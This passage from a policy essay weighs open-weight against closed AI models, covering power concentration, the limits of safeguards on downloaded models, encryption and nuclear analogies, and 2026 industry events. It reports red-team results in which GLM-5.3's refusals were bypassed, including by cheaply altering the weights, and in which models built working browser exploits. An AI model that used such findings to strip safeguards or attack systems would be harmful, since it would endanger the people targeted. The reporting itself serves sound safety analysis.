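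Exclusive access is the route most closely connected with internal-only models, and it is most dangerous under full control. Korinek and Vipra expect that if AI could do any cognitive work, a concentrated market would give those who control the AI unprecedented economic and political power. Government officials could also hold this control. After the American government began deciding who could use the most advanced models, investors and executives told Axios that they wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

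Partial openness should usually concentrate power no more than full control does. It could be worse, though, if it hides how concentrated power is. Legislators facing an acknowledged monopoly might insist on outside auditors and a division of authority. If thousands of models are free to download, legislators may believe that AI power is already widely shared and ask for neither. No study has tested whether open models have this effect.

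### What weaker open models can still do

An open model can limit what companies charge even if it is not the best model. Suppose a closed model is worth 10 to a customer, and an open one is worth 8 and costs 2 to run. The customer gains 6 from the open model, so the closed company can charge at most 4. Without the open model, it could charge up to 10. Korinek and Vipra report that in 2024 many observers thought the leading companies' prices barely covered their running costs, although competition among closed companies also kept prices down.

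Open models are also a fallback for people who cannot rely on a company or a government. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues in Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) that dissidents and journalists need models that run on their own machines, because a government can ask the operator of a hosted model what its users have asked. Many people also lack the bank card that a subscription requires. Gladstein is an advocate, but he admits that models small enough for a phone cannot yet run the AI assistants that activists need. The fallback is therefore most useful to organisations with good hardware, such as Hugging Face, which turned to an open model when hosted models refused to help it investigate a break-in.

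These benefits could bring the harm from concentrated power in a mixed regime well below the 7 in the example, but they do less about internal-only models. A cheap alternative cannot lower the price of a model that is not for sale, and researchers who study a published model may learn little about a stronger one they have never seen. A fallback helps defend against a seizure of power only if it is good enough to resist what the strongest model can do.

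Supporters of closed development reply that a lead held by careful developers is worth some concentration of power, because it buys time for safety work. Some evidence suggests that developers use their time this way. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model over possible critical risks in cybersecurity. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

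Rivals can also cancel out one company's caution. When the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one of three labs leaves its rivals' speed unchanged, and a larger one slows them only partly.

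Whether a lead makes a race between states safer depends on how hostile they are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if the rivalry is moderate or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a related finding that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. Keeping weights closed to protect a lead may therefore make a race safer between friendly countries but more dangerous between bitter enemies.

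## Safeguards and licence terms on downloadable models

Developers that publish a model's weights usually add some protection, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, removing dangerous material from its training data, or forbidding certain uses in the licence. Critics say that such a release combines the faults of full openness and full control, because determined attackers remove the safeguards while honest users are still restricted by them. The safeguards may also make people think the model is safer than it is.

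### Why safeguards weaken after a download

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it described three layers of protection, according to *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, an article in the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times (证券时报). One layer screens requests before they reach the model, another checks what the user is trying to do while the model works on an answer, and the third is the model's training to refuse. Z.ai said at the time that only the trained refusals would remain once the weights were public, since the other layers run on its servers.

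Refusals are easier to get past on a downloaded model than on a hosted one. Suppose each attempt to talk a model into helping has an independent 2 percent chance of success. If a hosted service closes an account after five suspicious requests, an attacker with one account succeeds about 10 percent of the time. A private copy has no such limit, and an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds about 87 percent of the time. Anyone who holds the weights can also alter the model, which a hosted service can refuse to allow.

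CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, called the safeguards of GLM-5.2, the previous version, "mixed". The safeguards let the model help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, but they seemed to resist manipulative prompts better than those of other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI noted that this resistance matters only for attacks through prompts, because people who run their own copy can get around the safeguards however robust they are.

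### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

In September 2026 Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested three ways of getting past GLM-5.3's refusals in a simulated world. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that they tried each method 50 times and the model complied 64, 92 and 100 percent of the time. With so few attempts, the true compliance rate for the least successful method could be anywhere from about 50 to 76 percent, but even 50 percent would be a poor result for a safeguard.

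The method that always worked involved altering the weights. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing and estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200. The altered model refused 2 to 12 percent of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90 percent, and answered science questions as well as before. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the release.

The loss of refusals matters more when a model is more capable. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned another known Chrome flaw into a working attack for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, with 20 minutes of human attention.

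Other testers also found the model capable but ranked it differently. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security research firm Irregular, the best result the firm had seen from an openly available model. According to Vonk, CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models. It scored 61.1 percent on the benchmark with the Chrome flaws, where the best American score was 100 percent. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks.

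Before these tests, there was some reason to think the danger was exaggerated. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an August article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cited a joint American and British test in July of another open-weight model, Kimi K3. The model did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the benchmark's 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in an average of 20. Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark came about two months later.

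Vonk, a blogger who usually argues for running models locally, points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in its conclusion. The company keeps its weights private, competes with the low-priced GLM-5.3, and ends its report by calling on governments to test later versions of that model. Anthropic also wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards" but did not mention that Z.ai had held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Vonk thinks both accounts can be true, since whatever Z.ai added turned out to be removable.

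Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models, but by Vonk's account two of the three are impossible against a hosted model. The comparison is therefore good evidence for the advantage of hosting, but it does not show that Z.ai trained its refusals badly. That would require a comparison with another downloadable model.

证券时报 covered Anthropic's report the next day. Its article included no reply from Z.ai but pointed out that the model did have safeguards. Z.ai has a commercial interest too. In mid-September, Z.ai said that 100 security companies had connected GLM models to their products and operations, and that cybersecurity was the first specialised field to bring it large-scale revenue.

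### Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

Before OpenAI published the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested the model on the assumption that somebody would remove the safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The altered versions were less capable in these areas than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk.

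On a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the larger version of gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, according to Zhang. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, both already downloadable, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology, and released it.

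This kind of test does not count the model's refusals as protection, so it cannot overrate them. But it shows only what one team managed to get the model to do before release, and others may do better later with new tools. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". OpenAI was also judging its own product, and its comparison with DeepSeek and Kimi is open to Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to marginal-risk arguments.

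### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that refuses to discuss pathogens still has the knowledge in its weights. Filtering the training data is meant to prevent the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of such text. Safeguards added after the main training had typically failed within a few dozen steps. The filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

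Filtering therefore lasts much longer than trained refusals, but it removes knowledge rather than skill. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool, so filtering hinders an attacker less if they can find the right documents. These models also had only 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than the models that cause the most concern, and a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the remaining data.

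A filter also has to be strict enough to be effective. OpenAI removed some material on biological and other weapons from gpt-oss's training data, and the model still scored close to human experts on the laboratory test. A strict filter may not be practical for hacking, because understanding how software fails also makes a model better at writing and repairing it. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, mentions a recent preprint that found no current method able to withstand every kind of tampering.

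Filtering is hard to undo, which is also its main disadvantage for honest users. A vaccine researcher with good engineers could remove a refusal that gets in the way, but would need lengthy retraining to teach a filtered model what it never learned. The developer could reduce this disadvantage by keeping an unfiltered version on its own servers for vetted scientists. Access to the dangerous subject would then be controlled while everything else was open, similar to the selective openness that Krakovna and Bostrom recommend.

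Many of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers work at EleutherAI and the British AI Security Institute, which have less commercial interest in the paper's result than Anthropic or Z.ai has in the safety of GLM-5.3. But EleutherAI publishes open models, so it has a reason to hope that they can be made safe.

### Licence terms

A licence restrains people who can be identified and sued. Meta's licence banned military use, but Chinese military users allegedly adopted its models anyway, as Özcan and colleagues point out.

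According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the model's licence requires certain licensees with more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months to pass a security review, set by Z.ai, before any commercial use. For nearly everyone else, the terms work like the MIT licence, which permits almost anything. GLM-5.3-Flash, the model that built the $20.40 attack, is under the MIT licence itself. A criminal group with no declared revenue would not need a review even if it followed the terms.

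Such a clause could still help if it led large cloud companies to monitor their customers. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, so many people who want to use it have to rent machines or use a company that runs the model for them. That company can screen requests and close accounts, which restores some of the protection Z.ai gave up by publishing the weights. Monitoring would not stop anyone who can afford private hardware or find a careless host.

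### Deterrence against friction

Whether safeguards are worth attaching to a download depends on how much casual misuse they deter and how much legitimate work they obstruct. Let B be the benefit of an unrestricted release, H the harm from casual misuse and S the harm from skilled attackers, who can remove any safeguard. If safeguards prevent a share d of the casual harm and cost a share f of the benefit, the outcomes are

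unrestricted release: B − H − S,

release with safeguards: (1 − f)B − (1 − d)H − S.

The safeguards improve the release if dH is greater than fB. S appears in both lines, so it cancels. Experts' ability to remove a safeguard is therefore not a reason to leave it out, though if S is large, it is a reason not to release the model at all.

The table uses the invented values B = 12, H = 6 and S = 5, and sets the outcome of withholding the model to 0.

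| Policy | Casual misuse deterred | Benefit lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | – | – | 0 |
| Release without safeguards | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Release with effective safeguards | 62% | 13% | 3.2 |
| Release with mediocre safeguards | 30% | 15% | 1.0 |
| Release with clumsy safeguards | 10% | 20% | −0.8 |

Releasing a model with clumsy safeguards is worse than either withholding it or releasing it without restrictions, but releasing it with effective safeguards is the best option. Commey assumed the 62 and 13 percent figures in the four-policy model of withholding, so they are not measurements either.

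The refusal rate is the closest thing to a measure of deterrence. GLM-5.3 originally refused over 90 percent of clearly harmful requests, which should stop someone who gives up after one refusal. But the rate doesn't measure how many people are deterred, because a person who is refused may lose interest, try again or download one of the modified versions. Those versions probably make the refusals a much weaker deterrent, although the cost of hardware still keeps some people away.

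A better measurement would also have to define casual misuse. Zhang finds that safety evaluations often leave the attacker's abilities vague, and proposes specifying six in advance: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A teenager and a small gang of fraudsters might both count as casual attackers, but the gang could easily pay $1,200 to remove a safeguard.

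The evidence on how much safeguards hinder honest users is mostly anecdotal. In the best-known case, safety filters on hosted models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in, and the staff turned to GLM-5.2. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing attacks, and stricter ones might have obstructed the investigators as the hosted filters did. Honest users can remove refusals too, but a small organisation may not have the skill, and a modified copy from a stranger could contain harmful changes.

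There is even less evidence of false confidence. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai promised to strengthen its safeguards before publishing GLM-5.3 and to limit the model's most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told them this showed that Chinese developers were becoming more sophisticated in managing the risks of open weights. Once the model was published, however, verification could apply only to people using Z.ai's own service. Someone who read only the announcement might have expected more protection than the download provided, but Z.ai had disclosed the limitation, and there is no record of anyone taking more risks because of the announcement.

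False confidence in safeguards would do the most damage by persuading a developer to release a model it should have withheld. Suppose that S in the example is 9 instead of 5. Release with the effective safeguards is then worth about −0.8, compared with −3 for unrestricted release. A developer that believed the safeguards also stopped half of the skilled attackers would expect about 3.7 and release the model. This would be worse than withholding it, but not worse than unrestricted release unless the false confidence also led defenders to neglect their own protection. Testing the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, guards against this error because it counts the harm from skilled attackers in full.

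## Earlier cases: export-grade encryption and civil nuclear technology

In the 1990s, American companies could sell encryption abroad freely only if it was weak enough to break. Since the 1950s, countries with nuclear technology have shared reactors and training while trying to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Both policies were compromises between free trade and strict control, and researchers have had time to examine their results.

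### Encryption weak enough to export

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. For most of the Cold War, American law classed encryption as a munition, so a company could export it only with a licence that named the foreign customer.

Full control would have meant keeping the research secret as well. When academics took up cryptography in the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal limits on what they could publish but did not get them, as Diffie and Landau (2005) recount in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. Full openness would have meant unrestricted export. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security compromised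 on quick export approval for products with keys of at most 40 bits.

Diffie and Landau doubt that either side liked the 40-bit key length. A personal computer of the time could find a 40-bit key in about a month, so it gave too little protection for a company's product plans. But the NSA has to decide in a fraction of a second whether a message is worth recording, and even weak encryption on a few percent of the world's traffic would have made that decision much harder.

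The limits then rose in steps, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* sets out in detail.

| From | What companies could export with little difficulty | Possible keys, compared with 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40-bit keys | 1 |
| late 1996 | 56-bit keys, if the company promised to add key recovery within two years | 65,536 |
| 1998 | 56-bit keys without the promise | 65,536 |
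| January 2000 | keys of any length, to most customers | no limit |

Key recovery means a third party keeps a spare key that the police can obtain. The government had already promoted Clipper, an 80-bit system with a trapdoor for itself, in 1993, but hardly anyone adopted it.

The computer that needed a month to break a 40-bit key would have needed more than 5,000 years for a 56-bit one. But if computers double in speed every 18 months, then after 16 doublings, or 24 years, one could break the 56-bit key in a month. A fixed limit on key length therefore gives less protection every year, and a student will later be able to break a key that only a rich intelligence agency can break quickly today.

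The rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, where the law did not restrict it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, most companies did not want to pay to make one version for Americans and another for export. Diffie and Landau add that selling two versions would have made it clear to foreign customers that they were getting the worse one. Many Americans therefore got the same products as foreign customers, designed to meet the export limit.

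Free software helped end the policy. The programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote an email encryption program, PGP, with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A grand jury investigated for over a year, then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily read, and the government did not challenge it. Online commerce needed strong encryption, foreign companies were willing to supply it, and the American government itself wanted to buy secure commercial products. Even so, Diffie and Landau judge that export controls held back encryption for forty of their fifty years.

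### Weak modes that outlived the rules

A web browser and a server agree on a type of encryption at the start of each secure connection. Web standards in the 1990s included weak "export-grade" modes so that American software could comply with export controls. These modes limited the public numbers used to set up a secret key to 512 bits. Such numbers have to be much longer than secret keys to be equally hard to break. Researchers first broke a 512-bit number of this kind in 1999. The U.S. Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 512-bit products a few months later (*Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations*, 2000).

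The weak modes no longer had a purpose, but many servers still supported them. Browsers had stopped asking for them, and experts believed that almost no servers still offered them, as the cryptographer Matthew Green recalled in *Attack of the week* (2015). Then researchers from INRIA, Microsoft Research and IMDEA discovered an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server could change the browser's request so that the server offered a weak key. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted the weak key although they had asked for a strong one. The attacker could then break the key and read or alter the traffic.

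Internet-wide scans found that more than 25 percent of secure web servers still supported the weak mode that FREAK exploits. Breaking one key took some hours and cost about $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). The attacker could often reuse the broken key until the server restarted. One of the keys researchers broke belonged to the NSA's public website.

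A second attack, Logjam, followed a few months later. It also tricks a server into using an export-grade mode, but it exploits a flaw in the web standard instead of a bug in particular browsers. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, reports a March 2015 scan in which 8.4 percent of the secure sites among the million most popular, about 45,100 sites, were vulnerable. Among all servers with certificates that browsers trust, the share was 3.4 percent. Most of the vulnerable servers used one of two standard 512-bit numbers. After about a week of computing for one of these numbers, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute.

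### Whether the compromise was worse than both ends

For foreign customers in the 1990s, weak export-grade encryption was probably better than none, because it kept out casual eavesdroppers, but worse than the strong encryption that free export would have allowed. For the NSA, the order was roughly the reverse.

The compromise was probably worse than either free export or a complete export ban by another measure, the web's exposure in 2015. Neither alternative would have given anyone a reason to write weak modes into the standards, since free export would have allowed strong products and a complete ban would have prohibited weak ones too. A complete ban would have left some foreign users without encryption, but a browser can at least show that a connection is unencrypted. In the FREAK and Logjam attacks, the browser showed the connection as secure while the attacker read the traffic.

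This is an example of an interior minimum, but only on a narrow measure. Virus Bulletin pointed out that an attacker needs control of part of the network between browser and server, which suits intelligence agencies better than ordinary criminals. Adrian and colleagues also found a larger weakness that had little to do with export rules, though it was far more expensive to exploit. Many servers shared the same few 1024-bit numbers, so a state willing to spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars on breaking one of them could have attacked 37.1 percent of the popular secure sites.

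The original compromise was only partly to blame for the damage, because server operators had fifteen years to switch off modes that nobody needed. A compromise that everyone regards as temporary can still do harm for decades if nobody is responsible for removing it.

### Sharing reactors and holding back the bomb

Governments first considered full control of nuclear technology. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, written for the American government, concluded that atomic weapons and atomic energy depend on "the same industry and same technology" (quoted in Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). It proposed an international authority that would own or run the dangerous activities everywhere, starting with the uranium mines. The United States took a version of this proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The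 United States then kept the technology largely to itself, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain did in 1952.

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful uses. Under the Atoms for Peace programme that followed, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. Other suppliers did the same. India got a research reactor from Canada and heavy water for it from the United States. Both were meant for peaceful purposes, but India extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

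The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made the compromise law, though India never joined. Countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire them, and in return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Miller cites critics who call this right a "giant loophole" because it can include enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that produce material for a bomb. A country can build the plants legally and decide later whether to use them for weapons.

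### Whether civil help spreads weapons

India's test shows that civil nuclear help can lead to a weapon, but not how often it does. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete one, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

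However, suppliers do not choose their partners at random. In a separate study, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann found that they sign agreements mainly for strategic reasons, and that concern about proliferation explains very little of their choices. An invented example shows how this could mislead. Suppose that 30 countries face serious threats and 70 do not, and that 20 percent of the threatened countries and 2 percent of the others seek a bomb whether or not they get help. If suppliers help 24 of the threatened countries and 26 of the others, about 11 percent of the countries that get help will seek a bomb, compared with 4 percent of those that do not. Help would appear to more than double the risk even though it had no effect.

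Fuhrmann's analysis accounts for security threats, but a government's private intentions are harder to measure, and a country that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for a reactor. Four scholars responded to the study in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had found in other work that sensitive assistance makes proliferation more likely, which suggests the kind of help matters.

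Miller asks a narrower question, whether countries that operate or are building nuclear power reactors are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017) reports that more than 15 countries have pursued weapons since the first power reactor opened, but only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan did so after starting an energy programme. Miller found no statistically significant link between energy programmes and either seeking or acquiring nuclear weapons.

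A statistically insignificant difference can still reflect a real effect. Under one definition of an energy programme, countries with one were more than twice as likely to start a weapons programme in a given year as countries without. CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons*, an advocacy article, quotes this figure against people who cite Miller as proof that nuclear power is harmless. But there were only 15 weapons programmes, five of them in countries with nuclear energy. If two of those five countries had started their weapons programmes slightly earlier, before their energy programmes, the doubling would disappear. These are too few cases to confirm a doubling or rule it out.

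Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, since many cooperation agreements never led to a power station. Miller accepts that energy programmes make it technically easier to build a bomb, but argues that they also have two political effects that make a weapons programme less likely. A country with an energy programme buys equipment abroad, accepts inspections and has large visible sites, so foreign governments are more likely to notice a secret weapons programme. It also has more to lose from sanctions, because they could cripple its power supply. Miller attributes both effects largely to governments that feared proliferation and attached conditions to the technology.

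This makes it hard to argue that the nuclear compromise was worse than both full openness and full control. Selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to anyone, without inspections, would very probably have produced more nuclear-armed states. American secrecy had not stopped the Soviet Union or Britain from building nuclear weapons, and continuing it would have given suppliers less influence over other countries. An international authority that controlled every mine and reactor might have done better, but that was not an option after 1946.

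### Waltz's case for more nuclear states

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that more nuclear states would mean fewer major wars. He reasoned that nuclear weapons make governments cautious, because even a small arsenal can do more damage than any conquest is worth. This resembles the argument for full openness in AI, that wide access protects everyone, but Waltz did not recommend handing out weapons. He favored a middle course. He thought a slow spread would be better than none, and also better than a fast one because new nuclear states would have time to learn.

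President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do, so control seems to have worked better than many people expected. But with so few nuclear states, nobody has seen the world Waltz described. The fact that nine states have avoided nuclear war with each other for decades is weak evidence about what thirty would do.

Even if a world of many nuclear states were stable, getting there would be dangerous, because a country close to a bomb gives its enemies a reason to attack while it still cannot retaliate. Many of the programmes that states have attacked were officially peaceful and under international inspection, according to an introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The best-known case is Israel's 1981 bombing of a French-supplied reactor in Iraq. A country could therefore be in more danger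 halfway to a weapon than with no programme or a finished arsenal.

### How far the cases resemble model weights

Encryption and nuclear technology differ from each other in the ways that matter most for AI.

| | Encryption software | Nuclear technology | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | almost nothing | a large plant and years of work | almost nothing |
| Physical bottleneck | none | enriched uranium or plutonium | chips, for training and for running large models |
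| Visibility to outsiders | very low | often high | low, once someone has downloaded them |
| Supplier's hold after delivery | none | fuel, parts and services | none |

Published weights are most like encryption software. Nobody could recall PGP, and a ban in one country could not stop programmers in another from adding strong encryption to free software. But a leading AI model requires a great deal of hardware, whereas one programmer could write PGP. Governments can therefore try to control AI before training, for instance by limiting chip exports, which was never possible for encryption. They lose most of that advantage once a developer publishes the weights.

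Encryption is also mainly defensive. A hospital that encrypts its records does not make anyone else less safe, although criminals can use encryption to hide. Many capable AI models help with both attack and defence, so the success of free encryption after 2000 is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone had a model that could break into computers.

Old compromises in encryption and AI also age differently. A weak encryption mode becomes more dangerous over time because faster computers can break it more easily. An old open-weight model becomes cheaper to run, but defenders repair the flaws it can find and get better models. A closer parallel to weak encryption is an old hosted model that a company keeps online with outdated safeguards, because attackers can choose the weakest version still available, as in the FREAK attack.

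Nuclear technology is a better comparison for hosted access than for downloads. Both of Miller's restraints depend on a continuing relationship, in which the supplier can inspect what the customer is doing and withhold something the customer needs, such as fuel. A summary of Miller's work by Harvard's Belfer Center warns that as the American nuclear industry declines, the United States has less trade it can use to enforce its conditions. A company that hosts its models can similarly monitor customers and cut off their access, but it can't do this to someone who has downloaded a model.

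The scale is also different. Inspectors have to watch a few dozen countries with large nuclear sites, whereas millions of people can download a model. One failure in the nuclear system has usually meant that one more state got a bomb. Rivals can try to deter that state, but deterrence does little against an anonymous criminal with a private copy of a model.

### Examples chosen in hindsight

People who favour open models tend to cite encryption, and people who favour control tend to cite nuclear weapons. Both groups know how their example turned out, but it was not obvious in 1992 that strong encryption would become essential to ordinary commerce, or in 1963 that nuclear weapons would remain rare.

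The same problem affects examples of compromises that went wrong. Suppose governments have partly controlled 20 technologies, and each compromise independently had a 10 percent chance of an embarrassing failure. The chance of at least one failure is then 88 percent, so finding one is weak evidence that compromises usually fail. The failures of export-grade encryption were given memorable names, FREAK and Logjam. By contrast, few people now remember that the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate than the military one until May 2000, when it switched the distortion off.

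Miller's study is more informative than a list of famous failures because it also counts the countries that built nuclear power stations and never sought a bomb. A fair test of whether partial control tends to be worse than both free access and strict control would also have to include the uneventful cases, and estimate what would have happened in each under the two alternatives.

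## Open and closed frontier models side by side, 2025 to 2026

In late 2026 the strongest AI models are closed and mostly American, and most of the best downloadable ones are Chinese and some months behind. This is the form of partial openness that matters most today. It grew out of separate decisions by companies in two rival countries, and no government chose it. The US and Chinese governments have both tried to adjust it, sometimes with results they can't have wanted.

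### How far behind the open models are

The gap between open and closed models depends on the task. British and American government testers put it at four to seven months in hacking. In building web pages, it briefly disappeared. On July 16, 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. Within a day, K3 had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for that task, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Yet in a joint American and British test that month, K3 was far weaker at hacking than the best closed models.

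Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report a much larger estimate from leading Chinese AI founders, who think a shortage of computing power leaves China roughly two years behind the United States. All these estimates could be right, since a follower can catch up on one popular task and still lack the means to train the next generation of models. The estimates also mainly compare released models. American companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the tests probably understate the distance to the real frontier.

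Many people use the followers' models anyway. A story from the state news agency Xinhua, published by Guangming Online as *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), cites Hugging Face data showing that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of the platform's downloads over the past year, more than any other country's. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one hosting company can serve millions of people from a single copy, while a hobbyist may download ten models and run none. By the Mozilla figures, open models do about a third of the world's AI work. If Chinese models did 41 percent of that work, matching their share of downloads, they would do about 14 percent of the total, but nobody has shown that the two shares match. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues therefore urge policymakers in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) to find out how people deploy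 these models before acting.

Wide adoption could also make countries dependent on China. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, compares open weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to build telephone networks in poorer countries. Ethiopia came to depend on such a network, and needed years and a rival supplier, also Chinese, to regain some bargaining power. The comparison holds for the servers, updates and support around a model, but it is weaker for the model itself because the customer keeps it.

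### From DeepSeek to the Fable 5 order

DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 and surprised people who had thought China was further behind. In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first with open weights since GPT-2. According to State of AI, their reasoning was close to that of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. Two months later investors put $2 billion into Reflection AI, which presents itself as America's open frontier laboratory and a Western answer to DeepSeek.

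Meta had been the best-known American publisher of open weights, but in 2026 it was reportedly preparing to offer its next generation of models only through an API, according to longform.social. It did not give up open weights altogether. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) links to Muse Glimmer, an open Meta model, as an example of one small enough for a personal device. If Meta keeps its best models closed, it will join Google and OpenAI in publishing weaker models and selling access to stronger ones.

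The American government took its most drastic step against closed models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Another article in Lawfare calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it.

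The government restricted hosted access, which made the most supervised way of using a powerful model less reliable. It had no comparable power over downloadable models from China.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

Moonshot released the full Kimi K3 system on July 27. By then, some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and 22 other companies signed the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026). It compares open weights to open-source software, which began by challenging the belief that companies had to control their code tightly and now supports most of the internet and much of the American military's computing.

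OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed the letter over the weekend, but Anthropic did not. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, as saying that the whole technology industry except Anthropic had come out in favour of open-source AI. Constantin adds that Anthropic had made the letter's argument on its own behalf in June, when the government cut off Fable 5. The two cases differ, because Anthropic could still have cut off anyone who misused Fable 5.

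Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 in a statement that the company published. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that a ban on their use by American businesses would protect companies like Anthropic from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

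Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government might build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Whether that government publishes the weights makes no difference to this danger, and the most dangerous model might be one that it trains in secret. The lesser worry is misuse and loss of control, where open weights do add risk. Amodei proposed three measures:

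- stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling;
- act against large-scale distillation, which in Amodei's view brings Chinese models to within a few months of American ones;
- require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed, in all countries including China.

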